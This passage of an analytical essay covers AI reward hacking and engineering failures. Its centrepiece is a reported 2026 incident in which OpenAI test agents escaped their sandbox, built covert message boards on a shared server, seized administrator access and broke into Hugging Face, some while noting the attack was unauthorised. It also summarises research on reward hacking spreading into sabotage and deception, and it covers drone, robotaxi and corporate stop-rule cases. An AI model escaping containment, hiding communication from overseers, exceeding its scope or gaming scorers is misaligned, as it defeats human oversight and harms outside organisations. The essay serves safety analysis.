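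On the day, the technician sees only a robot in the walkway, but the scores show whether training is discouraging or encouraging these trips. Training discourages them if they scored worse than the robot's other trips and encourages them if they scored better. The supplier can also count how often saved versions of the robot from different stages of training enter the walkway. A supplier who just waits for the problem to go away is assuming that it came from exploration.

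### How a rare shortcut takes over

Suppose an agent can attempt a set of tasks by an intended route or an unintended one. At first it takes the unintended route in only 1% of attempts, but that route succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 20% for the intended one. After each round, training sets each route's share of attempts to its share of the successes. Real training algorithms are more complicated and take smaller steps, but they also shift attempts toward the route that succeeds more often.

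In the first 1,000 attempts, the agent takes the unintended route 10 times and succeeds 9 times. It takes the intended route 990 times and succeeds 198 times. The unintended route therefore accounts for 9 of the 207 successes, or about 4%, and this becomes its share of attempts in the next round. Each round multiplies the ratio of unintended to intended attempts by 4.5, because the unintended route succeeds 90% of the time and the intended route 20%.

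| Rounds of training | Attempts by the unintended route | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% |
| 1 | 4% | 23% |
| 2 | 17% | 32% |
| 3 | 48% | 54% |
| 4 | 81% | 76% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% |

The behaviour is easiest to miss at the start of training, when it would also be easiest to correct. A developer who reads 50 attempts at that point has about a 60% chance of seeing no use of the unintended route. The overall success rate, which developers are likely to watch most closely, quadruples in five rounds, even though the agent has not improved at the intended route.

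Catching some of the cheating may only slow this down. If the grader detects half of the attempts by the unintended route and gives them no points, that route still succeeds 45% of the time, more than twice as often as the intended one. It makes up 57% of attempts after six rounds. Its share would shrink only if the grader caught more than 78% of those attempts.

The problem is worse when a task cannot be solved as intended, because the agent can then earn reward only by cheating in a way the grader misses. But if the agent becomes good enough at the intended route to succeed 90% of the time, the shortcut loses its advantage.

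### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, describes in some detail what staff saw and did, but says little about their reasons.

On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. They focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response, so the history of the warnings comes mostly from the company's account.

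For many training and test tasks, OpenAI gave its agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. But they could install software from an internal server that many of them shared.

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through the software server and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the server to get onto the internet. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say how the team interpreted this or whom it told.

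On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Responders traced the activity to agents in the test, which were using a server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, but responders did not find evidence of this until July.

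The agents' traffic overwhelmed the server late on 4 July. The next day, responders found the unauthorised administrator access and took the server offline. They closed the route the agents had used, withdrew a shared credential and rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the message board. OpenAI told the maker of the server software about the flaw. After the rebuild, three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

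Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside the company's systems, and investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) cites a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI did not notice the attack until after the FBI had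 been told of it.

### What the July repair left in place

The responders in July had correctly identified the flaw that gave the agents control of the server. But the failure also happened because the agents kept looking for a way out, and closing one route did not stop them looking. They soon found another flaw that nobody had known about.

Wiping the message board could not undo anything the agents had learned from using it. The internal research model that did most of the damage had trained during the weeks when its agents could use the server to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the server, then ran the same model on it.

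The three failed attempts after the rebuild were weak evidence that the repair had worked. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, all three would fail 73% of the time. OpenAI also had little to limit the harm if it happened again, because the barrier between the agents and the internet included the server the agents had just taken over.

The record does not establish that the restart was overconfident, because OpenAI does not report how sure anyone was. OpenAI says that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent" to the leaders of the July response. A team had seen the board in May and responders had identified it on 27 June, so the leaders lacked information that others in the company had. This is closer to what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy than to overconfidence.

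The advice of 27 June is closer to a dismissed early failure, because the staff who gave it were working from an investigation that had found the message board. But OpenAI reports only the advice, not the reasoning behind it. Perhaps the staff thought suspicious network activity was normal in a test that asks agents to hack software. If so, they needed to check whether the agents were attacking their assigned targets or OpenAI's own network. This is a guess, and they may have had another reason.

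### What the training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found cases in which agents had been rewarded for going out of bounds. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original program. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time directly and was also rewarded.

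This sort of probing became more frequent over part of a training run that contributed to the internal model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but more serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this began as a side effect of training agents to work together using a collaboration tool it had provided.

The two-route example predicts that a shortcut that earns rewards will become more common. But an agent that is becoming more capable may also find more ways out, even if it isn't rewarded for doing so. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to repeat the run without rewarding the probing. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did later. It also measured the trends after the incident, with monitors it had improved using what it knew about the incident.

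Developers cannot simply penalise every shortcut. Most of the cheating that OpenAI found was looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code, and a customer might be pleased with an agent that did this. OpenAI says this makes it hard to draw the boundary between cheating and acceptable shortcuts during training. It also says it is difficult, in very large training runs, to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

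ExploitGym had the same problem. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the experts who built the test suspected that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's models came to the same conclusion. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent.

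An unsolved task may still be solvable, and agents would naturally ask for help with the hardest ones. But Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Many had already worked out the answer they needed to submit, but thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI says the scorer did not check this. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal solutions. A developer therefore can't assume that agents will stop breaking rules when breaking them earns no reward. They may continue out of habit or because they believe they will be rewarded.

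### Whether reward hacking spreads to other misconduct

Some researchers suspect that when an agent learns to cheat on coding tasks, it also becomes more likely to deceive people or sabotage their work. They call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to others. But the cheating may stay confined to coding tasks.

The strongest evidence for this comes from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025 they reported on models that had learned to reward hack in Anthropic's own coding environments. The models went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' aims. OpenAI found a milder effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). When researchers trained its o3-mini model to reward hack, it became more deceptive about its use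 of tools and more likely to sabotage oversight. Both behaviours declined in a comparison model.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) later repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with openly available models. The models reliably learned to hack in most versions of the experiment, but wider misconduct followed only sometimes. In one test, a model acting as a trading assistant could gain more influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. Two training runs of the same small model, differing only in their random starting point, produced models that did this 65% and 39% of the time. A larger model from the same family did it 25% and 15% of the time.

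In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov found that learning to cheat in training led to almost no other misconduct. They trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide variety of coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat and did so on some unfamiliar tasks, but they scored about zero on tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar misconduct. The one exception was a test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training too. In the middle of training, the researchers also added a prompt that told a model never to cheat. The model obeyed for a while, then went back to cheating, and still showed no other misconduct.

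Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition. They concede that longer or better training might have changed this, and that nearly all their tasks involved software. A commenter on their post claimed that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is.

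Whether developers permit cheating may also affect what a model learns from it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B models on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the models could pass only by cheating. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time, and they behaved worse on tests of blackmail, framing a colleague and other misconduct. Misconduct did not increase in models that never learned to cheat, or in models whose training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, although the models given permission cheated just as much. One explanation is that a model with permission learns to do something its developers allow rather than to break rules.

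The researchers then tried giving the model the same message before training began. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and kept to this view when challenged, so a developer who had only interviewed it would have thought the precaution had worked. But once it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than reward hackers that had never seen the documents. Its training runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

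Researchers agree more widely that the cheating itself can carry over to new tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that it spread to unfamiliar domains, and that an imperfect reward and enough training pressure can produce cheating in an otherwise well-behaved model. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* also found some evidence that rewarding fairly harmless cheating leads to cheating elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reward hacking can persist even when the exploit changes. Yudelson and Ivanov also saw cheating carry over, though less than they expected.

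Even this narrower finding makes repairs like the one in July doubtful. Developers can remove the loophole behind a single trick, but if an agent has learned to look for loopholes, they will have to keep finding new ones before it does, or change the training.

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the automated scorer, and many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task but went ahead. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, and the incident does not show that they had become malicious in general.

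### An outlier or a known pattern

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". By this it means the impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long periods and the messages that drew agents away from their own tasks. It also stresses that the agents ran under reduced safeguards because the test was meant to measure the most they could do. When the company later gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, it found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100.

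That is good evidence that customers faced a much smaller risk than the July test would suggest. It is weaker evidence that the incident was a fluke, because the safeguards were off by design and OpenAI would have kept running tests that way. A hundredfold reduction also might not have prevented an attack. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents that took part, about seven would have remained, although so few might have achieved much less.

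The word "rare" is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own chronology. Unsolved tasks made up more than a fifth of the test, and the company had trained the internal model to persist. Agents built one message board in May and another the day after the tests restarted. The full-scale attack on an outside company was unusual, but the behaviour that led to it had recurred for two months.

Critics focus on those two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls the training the most uncomfortable part of the report, because rewards can turn an escape into "a learned habit". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the company treats the problem as mostly ordinary. He writes that a team saw agents using a message board in late May and decided not to interfere or tell anyone higher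 up. OpenAI's account says that the team saw the activity but does not say what it decided.

OpenAI has conceded part of this criticism. It wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". Only the second wording amounts to an admission that the lack of an earlier response was a failing. OpenAI also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had already used similar monitoring on many training runs, but not on these tests. It has since adopted rules for when staff must pause a run.

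A month later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident. They were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the company added no security measures. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told The New York Times that OpenAI took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. (The newspaper is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which it disclosed in the article.)

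If the employees' account is right, this is the deaf effect, since the warning reached people who could act on it. But the warning was about monitoring in general, and the newspaper's report does not connect it to the message board. The warning therefore cannot show that executives knew what the agents were doing.

The reply does not show what the executives believed about the danger, either. They may have thought the models were safely contained, or that the risk was worth taking to meet a deadline. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, assumes something like the latter in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) and blames a "greedy company" for a bad choice. He may be right, but a deadline can also keep people from examining a risk closely enough to weigh it.

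Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research nonprofit, blames the company's practices rather than its motives. He told The New York Times that OpenAI seemed to have had very bad security and "sloppy model training practices", though he added that other AI companies were not much better. The newspaper counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked or tried to breach organisations, hidden mistakes or done other things nobody had told them to do. That count also makes it harder to defend calling the July attack an "outlier", unless the word refers only to the attack's scale.

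### What a "misconfigured test" explains

OpenAI's models have attacked real organisations during tests, and the New York Times reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed similar escapes. Anthropic said in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

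A misconfiguration can explain how an agent was able to reach a real organisation. It may also explain why the agent attacked, depending on what the agent had been told. If a company asks an agent to break into a practice server but somebody enters a real server's address by mistake, the agent attacks the real server because it is following its instructions. Correcting the address removes the cause, so the company can fairly call the incident a configuration error.

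Now suppose that the practice server has the right address, but somebody has left an internet connection open. The agent gets stuck, goes online and breaks into another company to look for the answer. Closing the connection would have prevented the attack, so that repair is necessary. But the open connection did not make the agent attack anyone. Suppose two developers each gave 1,000 agents the same connection. If five of the first developer's agents attacked somebody and 600 of the second's did, the difference would lie in the agents.

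The Hugging Face attack is much more like the case of the open connection. OpenAI had unintentionally left impossible tasks in its training and tests, and its server had unknown flaws. But agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the intended scope and that the attack was arguably unauthorised. A few refused to take part, and one called it "clearly unethical". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. Some agents influenced others, so the 533 choices were not independent, but the refusals show that the opportunity alone did not determine what an agent would do.

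For the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta, what the agents wrote about their targets would be useful evidence, because mistaking a real company for part of the exercise is a different error from attacking one the agent had identified as real. The developers could also recreate the misconfiguration with decoy targets and count how many agents attack something they were not assigned. If hardly any do, the company has good reason to treat the incident as a configuration error, but if many do, it has found a tendency that could reappear whenever agents have the opportunity.

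A mistake in setting up a training run can also have permanent effects on the resulting model. Some of the worst behaviour that Golechha and colleagues saw came from models they had accidentally trained with the wrong combination of settings. Correcting the settings would have let them train the next model as planned, but it would not have changed the models they already had.

The same is true of the model that attacked Hugging Face. In early July, OpenAI repaired the server and put the model back into use. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it.

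## When failing early is sound practice, and what makes an organisation stop

OpenAI stopped using the model that had attacked Hugging Face, but a developer that abandoned every system after a serious failure would never finish one. Many engineers deliberately push their machines until they fail, because a crash on a test range does much less harm than the same crash in service. This is a good reason to tolerate early failures, but a company can give it just as easily when it does not know why its machine crashed.

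### The case for testing until something breaks

An engineer who hangs 100 kg from a new bracket and sees it hold learns that it can carry 100 kg. If she keeps adding weight until it snaps at 340 kg, she learns its margin of safety and can see from the pieces which part is weakest.

Tests that everybody expects to succeed also teach little. In information theory, the less certain an outcome was beforehand, the more information it carries. By that measure, a test with a 1% chance of failing yields, on average, at most about a twelfth as much information as a test with an even chance. A developer whose tests never fail may have an excellent system or may be testing it too gently. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe repeats roboticists' description of staged demonstrations as "doomed to succeed".

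Some faults appear only in operation, because nobody thought of the conditions that trigger them. Anduril, an American company that makes military drones and the software to control them, sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. The Reuters report *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites a source who said the company had misunderstood how the terrain and Russian jamming of satellite navigation could derail flight plans. Anduril could have simulated jamming at home, but only the kinds it already knew about. It redesigned the drone and delivered the new model, the Ghost X, in December 2023.

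Waiting can also lead to deaths. A soldier who has no drone today may have to scout on foot, so Anduril argues that an "85 percent solution" now is better than a perfect one that comes too late. This argument is convincing if the missing 15% means that the drone sometimes fails to find anything, but less so if it means that the drone sometimes falls on people nearby.

Madeline Hart defends Anduril's methods by arguing that, during the Cold War, testing to failure helped the United States build better weapons faster than the Soviet Union did. She co-wrote a book with the chief technology officer of Palantir, another defence contractor, so she is not a neutral judge. But it is hard to dispute her point that an explosion on the test range is better than one on the battlefield.

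The aircraft maker General Atomics followed this method when it lost a prototype. On 6 April 2026 its YFQ-42A, a semi-autonomous uncrewed fighter, crashed shortly after take-off without injuring anyone. The company paused flight tests but continued testing on the ground. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the company, by its own account, traced the crash to the autopilot's calculations about the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and changed the software before flying again. General Atomics stayed in the programme despite the pause, and in June the Air Force chose both its aircraft and Anduril's competing Fury for the next phase of development, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Says 2nd CCA Exercise With Air Combat Command’s EOU*.

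The argument for testing to failure goes wrong when any result can count as a success. If a successful flight shows that the drone works and a crash shows that the company is learning, no test could count against the drone.

### Anduril's drones and boats

In November 2025, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal reported a series of failures in Anduril's systems. Earlier that month, an Altius, a winged drone that can carry out surveillance or deliver munitions, dived 8,000 feet into the ground after an aircraft released it over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. According to Sherwood News's summary of the Journal's report, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software shut down during a Navy test, creating a hazard for other vessels. That summer, one of the company's counter-drone systems crashed and started a 22-acre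 fire at an airport.

Shannon Prior, a spokesperson for Anduril, told Reuters that the incidents Reuters had documented were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that test failures were a natural and intentional part of the company's work. Anduril then published a longer reply, which is summarised in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company wrote that it runs thousands of tests a year and does fail "a lot". It accused its critics of picking out a few facts and suggested that their stories came from a common source. Even if that source was a rival with a motive for passing on the test results, the results could still be accurate.

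Several commentators took Anduril's side, at least partly. A writer for Semafor thought the company was doing very well if the worst criticism of it was that its products sometimes failed in testing. Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn’t Ready Yet* is more critical of the company, but also accepts that test failures are part of the process and do not disqualify a product.

Anduril gave specific repairs for some of the failures:

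| Failure | What Anduril says it did |
|---|---|
| Ghost X spun and crashed near soldiers in Germany, January 2025 | Found a rotor problem, fixed it and validated the fix |
| Drone boats needed towing to shore | Fixed a software fault before testing resumed |
| Altius launch tube recoiled during checks at another site | Paused the demonstration, fixed the software and flew successfully two days later |
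| Early security reviews found weaknesses in the test version of a command system | Corrected them within weeks |

These responses are all sensible, and nothing in the public record contradicts them. But Chomsky's summary of the reply gives no cause or fix for either of the two drone crashes at Eglin, and the recoiling launch tube seems to have been a separate problem.

The Eglin flights are also a doubtful example of pushing a machine to its limit. According to Reuters, the Air Force wanted to see whether the Altius could take flight and conduct surveillance, which is its intended job. Anduril had described it as ready for battle and had sent drones of this type to Ukraine and Taiwan. Dropping one from an aircraft may be harder than launching it from the ground, and a new version may have new faults. Even so, these drones were attempting their normal job when they failed, unlike a bracket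 that an engineer deliberately loads past its rating until it breaks.

### Amazon's delivery drones

Amazon's drones at first crashed mostly during development. At least eight crashed in 13 months around 2021, and one of those crashes caused a large fire, according to BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building*. Two more drones crashed in Oregon in December 2024, and Amazon said it had fixed the software problems that caused the crashes.

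Bloomberg later reported, citing NTSB records, that the drones in the Oregon crashes had received faulty readings from a laser sensor in light rain. The readings led the software to register a landing and cut power to the propellers in mid-air. Amazon's previous model had physical switches that detected contact with the ground, but the new one did not. The company denied that the switches would have prevented the crashes. AECL made a similar design choice when it replaced hardware interlocks with software in the Therac-25.

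Crashes then followed in places where Amazon was making deliveries:

- In October 2025 two drones hit a crane in Arizona, and medical staff evaluated one person for smoke inhalation. Amazon suspended the service in the area.
- In November 2025 a drone leaving a home in Waco, Texas, caught a cable and cut it with a propeller, as SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* reports. The drone then landed.
- In February 2026 a drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, a few weeks after deliveries began there. Amazon apologised, arranged repairs and began looking for the cause.
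- In November 2026 a drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit, according to Betz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*.

The software correction after Oregon may have worked perfectly. Cutting power in the rain and flying into a crane are different faults, so an engineer counting repeats of the Oregon fault could still have a count of zero, while someone living under the route would count every crash. In about 13 months, Amazon's drones had hit a crane, a cable, a building and a power line, which suggests a broader difficulty with detecting or avoiding obstacles, though the causes may turn out to be unrelated. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that the FAA and the NTSB are investigating the Michigan crash.

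These crashes did little damage, and Amazon can reasonably compare them with the harm delivery vans do. But the company wants its drones to deliver 500 million packages a year by 2029. At one crash per million deliveries, they would crash about 500 times a year, or roughly ten times a week, mostly where people live.

### Five conditions for learning from failure

The replies from both companies would sound much the same whether or not they were learning. Five conditions help to tell the difference:

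1. The possible harm falls only on people who accepted the risk.
2. Somebody records every failure, and also the number of attempts.
3. Engineers reproduce the cause.
4. Before the repaired system runs, they predict how its failures will change.
5. A repeat has a consequence that they fixed in advance.

The warehouse should have asked what caused its robot's failure and whether the repair would work. A company can answer these questions by reproducing the cause and predicting the repair's effect. Confining the harm is a stricter condition than limiting it, because a company that limits the harm to one broken arm still has no right to break a stranger's arm. Keeping a complete record and setting the consequence of failure in advance prevent the company from changing its standard as failures accumulate, which is what NASA did with the O-rings.

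Anduril met the condition about harm at Eglin, where the drones fell on a military range and Reuters mentions no injuries. It met the condition less well elsewhere, since the Navy test endangered other vessels and the fire spread beyond the machine under test. The soldiers in Germany had joined an exercise, which carries some risk, but they probably did not expect a drone to crash beside them. Amazon's customers choose drone delivery, but their neighbours don't, and the drones hit an apartment building and someone's garage.

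The public records are poor in both cases. Anduril told Reuters that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but didn't say how those flights ended, and Reuters could not determine how many had failed. Two crashes could be called "isolated examples" whether they happened in 400 similar launches, a failure rate of 0.5%, or in five, a rate of 40%. Anduril presumably knows how many launches it has made and how many failed, so it may meet the condition privately. Amazon's crashes are easier to count because people see them and federal agencies investigate, but a count of crashes isn't enough to calculate a failure rate without the number of flights.

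The Ghost X is Anduril's best example of reproducing the cause of a failure. The company found a specific faulty part, fixed it and says it validated the fix. Army units have since flown the model for many hours, although Anduril's figures show more about how much it was used than about how often its rotors failed. Amazon gave a specific cause for what happened in Oregon, but it was still investigating the Richardson collision when it began deliveries in Kansas City a few days later. If the Richardson drone hit the building because of a fault shared by all Amazon's drones, the new service had that fault from its first day.

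Neither company has published a prediction of what a repair would achieve. Anduril cites the successful Altius flight two days after the launch-tube repair as evidence that the repair worked. But if the fault had occurred on only one launch in five, an unrepaired drone would also have flown successfully 80% of the time. A useful prediction would be that no more than one of the next 200 launches will fail this way, and it would include a date by which the company will report the result.

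With a fixed consequence, for example, a second unexplained dive would stop all air launches until engineers had reproduced the first. Neither company has announced such a rule. On the day of the failed demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million, partly for testing. Officials had probably agreed the purchase long before, so it isn't evidence that they ignored the crash, but it does show that the crash had no immediate effect on sales. Amazon's suspension in Arizona was a real consequence, but Amazon chose it after the event. As far as the public record shows, General Atomics didn't announce a rule in advance either, so a company can respond well without one, but the rule is meant for cases where stopping would be much more expensive.

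### Who learns, and at whose risk

Stilgoe, who studies how societies govern new technology, asks who is learning from self-driving cars, what they are learning and how. The condition about consent also raises the question of who bears the risk while they learn.

His main example is Joshua Brown, who died in Florida in May 2016 when his Tesla, steering itself on Autopilot, drove under a white truck crossing the road. Tesla described Autopilot as being in a "public beta phase", the software industry's term for an unfinished product that customers try out. Brown was an enthusiast and had some idea of what he was trying, but the truck driver and everyone else on the road had not agreed to take part. A spokesman for Cadillac, which had delayed a similar feature, said his company would not "beta test" with customers.

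Tesla learned from the crash, although it had called the circumstances exceptional. Within months it sent its cars new software that relied more on radar, gave drivers more warnings and locked them out of Autopilot if they ignored the warnings. Tesla could update the whole fleet after one car's failure, an advantage no human driver has. Outsiders learned much less. According to an NTSB investigator, the car's data showed that it had not detected the truck, but the data was "not sufficient to let us know why". Stilgoe calls this the privatization of learning. A rival whose cars had the same weakness could not learn about it from Tesla's data, so its customers might have to discover it again.

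Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, answered critics by estimating that Autopilot would have saved half a million lives a year if every car had it. Even if the estimate were right, it covers only the total number of deaths, not who agreed to the risk or whether others could check the claim. But the benefit also matters, because if careful testing delayed a system that saved lives, the people who died in the meantime would not have consented to the delay either.

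By this standard, Anduril's arrangement has an advantage over Amazon's. The Air Force, Anduril's customer, ran the Eglin demonstration and wrote its own summary, so it learned about the failure without depending on Anduril. The owner of a Michigan garage hit by an Amazon drone depends on Amazon and two federal agencies to find out why it happened.

Developers of AI agents can also keep failures private, even those that affect outsiders. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had made on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The company may have recorded and studied the incident, but nobody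 else could learn from it until outsiders found the posts.

### A rule inside the company

A stop rule specifies in advance when a system must be halted. OpenAI introduced something close to one after the July breach. Automated monitors examine what its agents write and do, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

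The important change is to the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff had traced an alert to agents and still advised against stopping the run. Under the new rule, if the alert counted as severe, confirming the activity would be a reason to pause, without anyone having to show that it was dangerous. At BART and NASA, people who wanted to stop had to prove their case to colleagues who wanted to continue.

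A rule like this is also faster than a management meeting, but agents can act faster still. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days of the July attack, an average of nearly 300 an hour. About that many could happen if it took 30 minutes to raise the alarm and another 30 to decide. OpenAI is therefore also building a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond. Separate barriers have to limit what agents can do in the meantime.

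The rule is worded as an expectation, and it still depends on OpenAI, which can change it like any other internal policy. The people who decide whether an alert is false may be the ones whose work would stop, and they may be facing a release date. OpenAI says it will also define who can pause an activity and who can approve its return. The power to approve a return deserves as much attention as the power to pause, because in July the company stopped and repaired its server, then restarted the tests two days later.

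### A regulator and Cruise

A regulator can stop a company against its will, as California did in October 2023 with Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors.

By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars run by Cruise and Waymo got in its crews' way. Some cars stopped in front of fire engines, and others drove into emergency scenes. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission, which had overseen BART half a century earlier, still voted three to one to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed.

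On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over after a collision is normally safe, so Cruise had programmed the car to do it. It was dangerous here because the software did not detect that a person was under the car. Similarly, in many of the incidents the fire department complained about, a car stopped when its software could not determine how to proceed, which protected its passengers but not the people waiting for the fire engine behind it. A stop rule for a machine therefore has to specify a state that is safe for everybody nearby, and halting on the spot may not achieve that.

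Cruise staff met officials the next day. The DMV later said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, not from Cruise. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were not safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown officials the full video. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

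Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and it reported in January 2024. It found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, but internet problems interrupted it in some meetings, and staff did not mention the dragging themselves. The firm did not find that they had set out to deceive the regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. The findings should be treated with some caution because the companies paid for the investigation, but the firm's criticisms were severe and it published them in detail. In 2024 Cruise accepted a criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

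The suspension removed the danger, since within days no Cruise car was driving without a person at the wheel. But it came 22 days after the crash, partly because the regulator relied on the company for information, as the FAA had with MCAS. Acting on the earlier warnings might not have prevented the injury, because blocking a fire engine is a different failure from dragging a pedestrian. Halving the fleet lowered the chance of any crash, but half the cars were still driving.

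Cruise never restarted its driverless service. General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited the cost of expanding and growing competition. The suspension probably contributed, but a profitable company might have survived it. Other companies could learn either to report bad news fully or to avoid giving regulators any reason to investigate. The DMV's order supports the first lesson, because the DMV punished Cruise for leaving out information as well as for what its car did.

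Regulators can also check afterwards whether a repair worked, as NHTSA is now doing with Waymo's school-bus recall.

### Outside investigators

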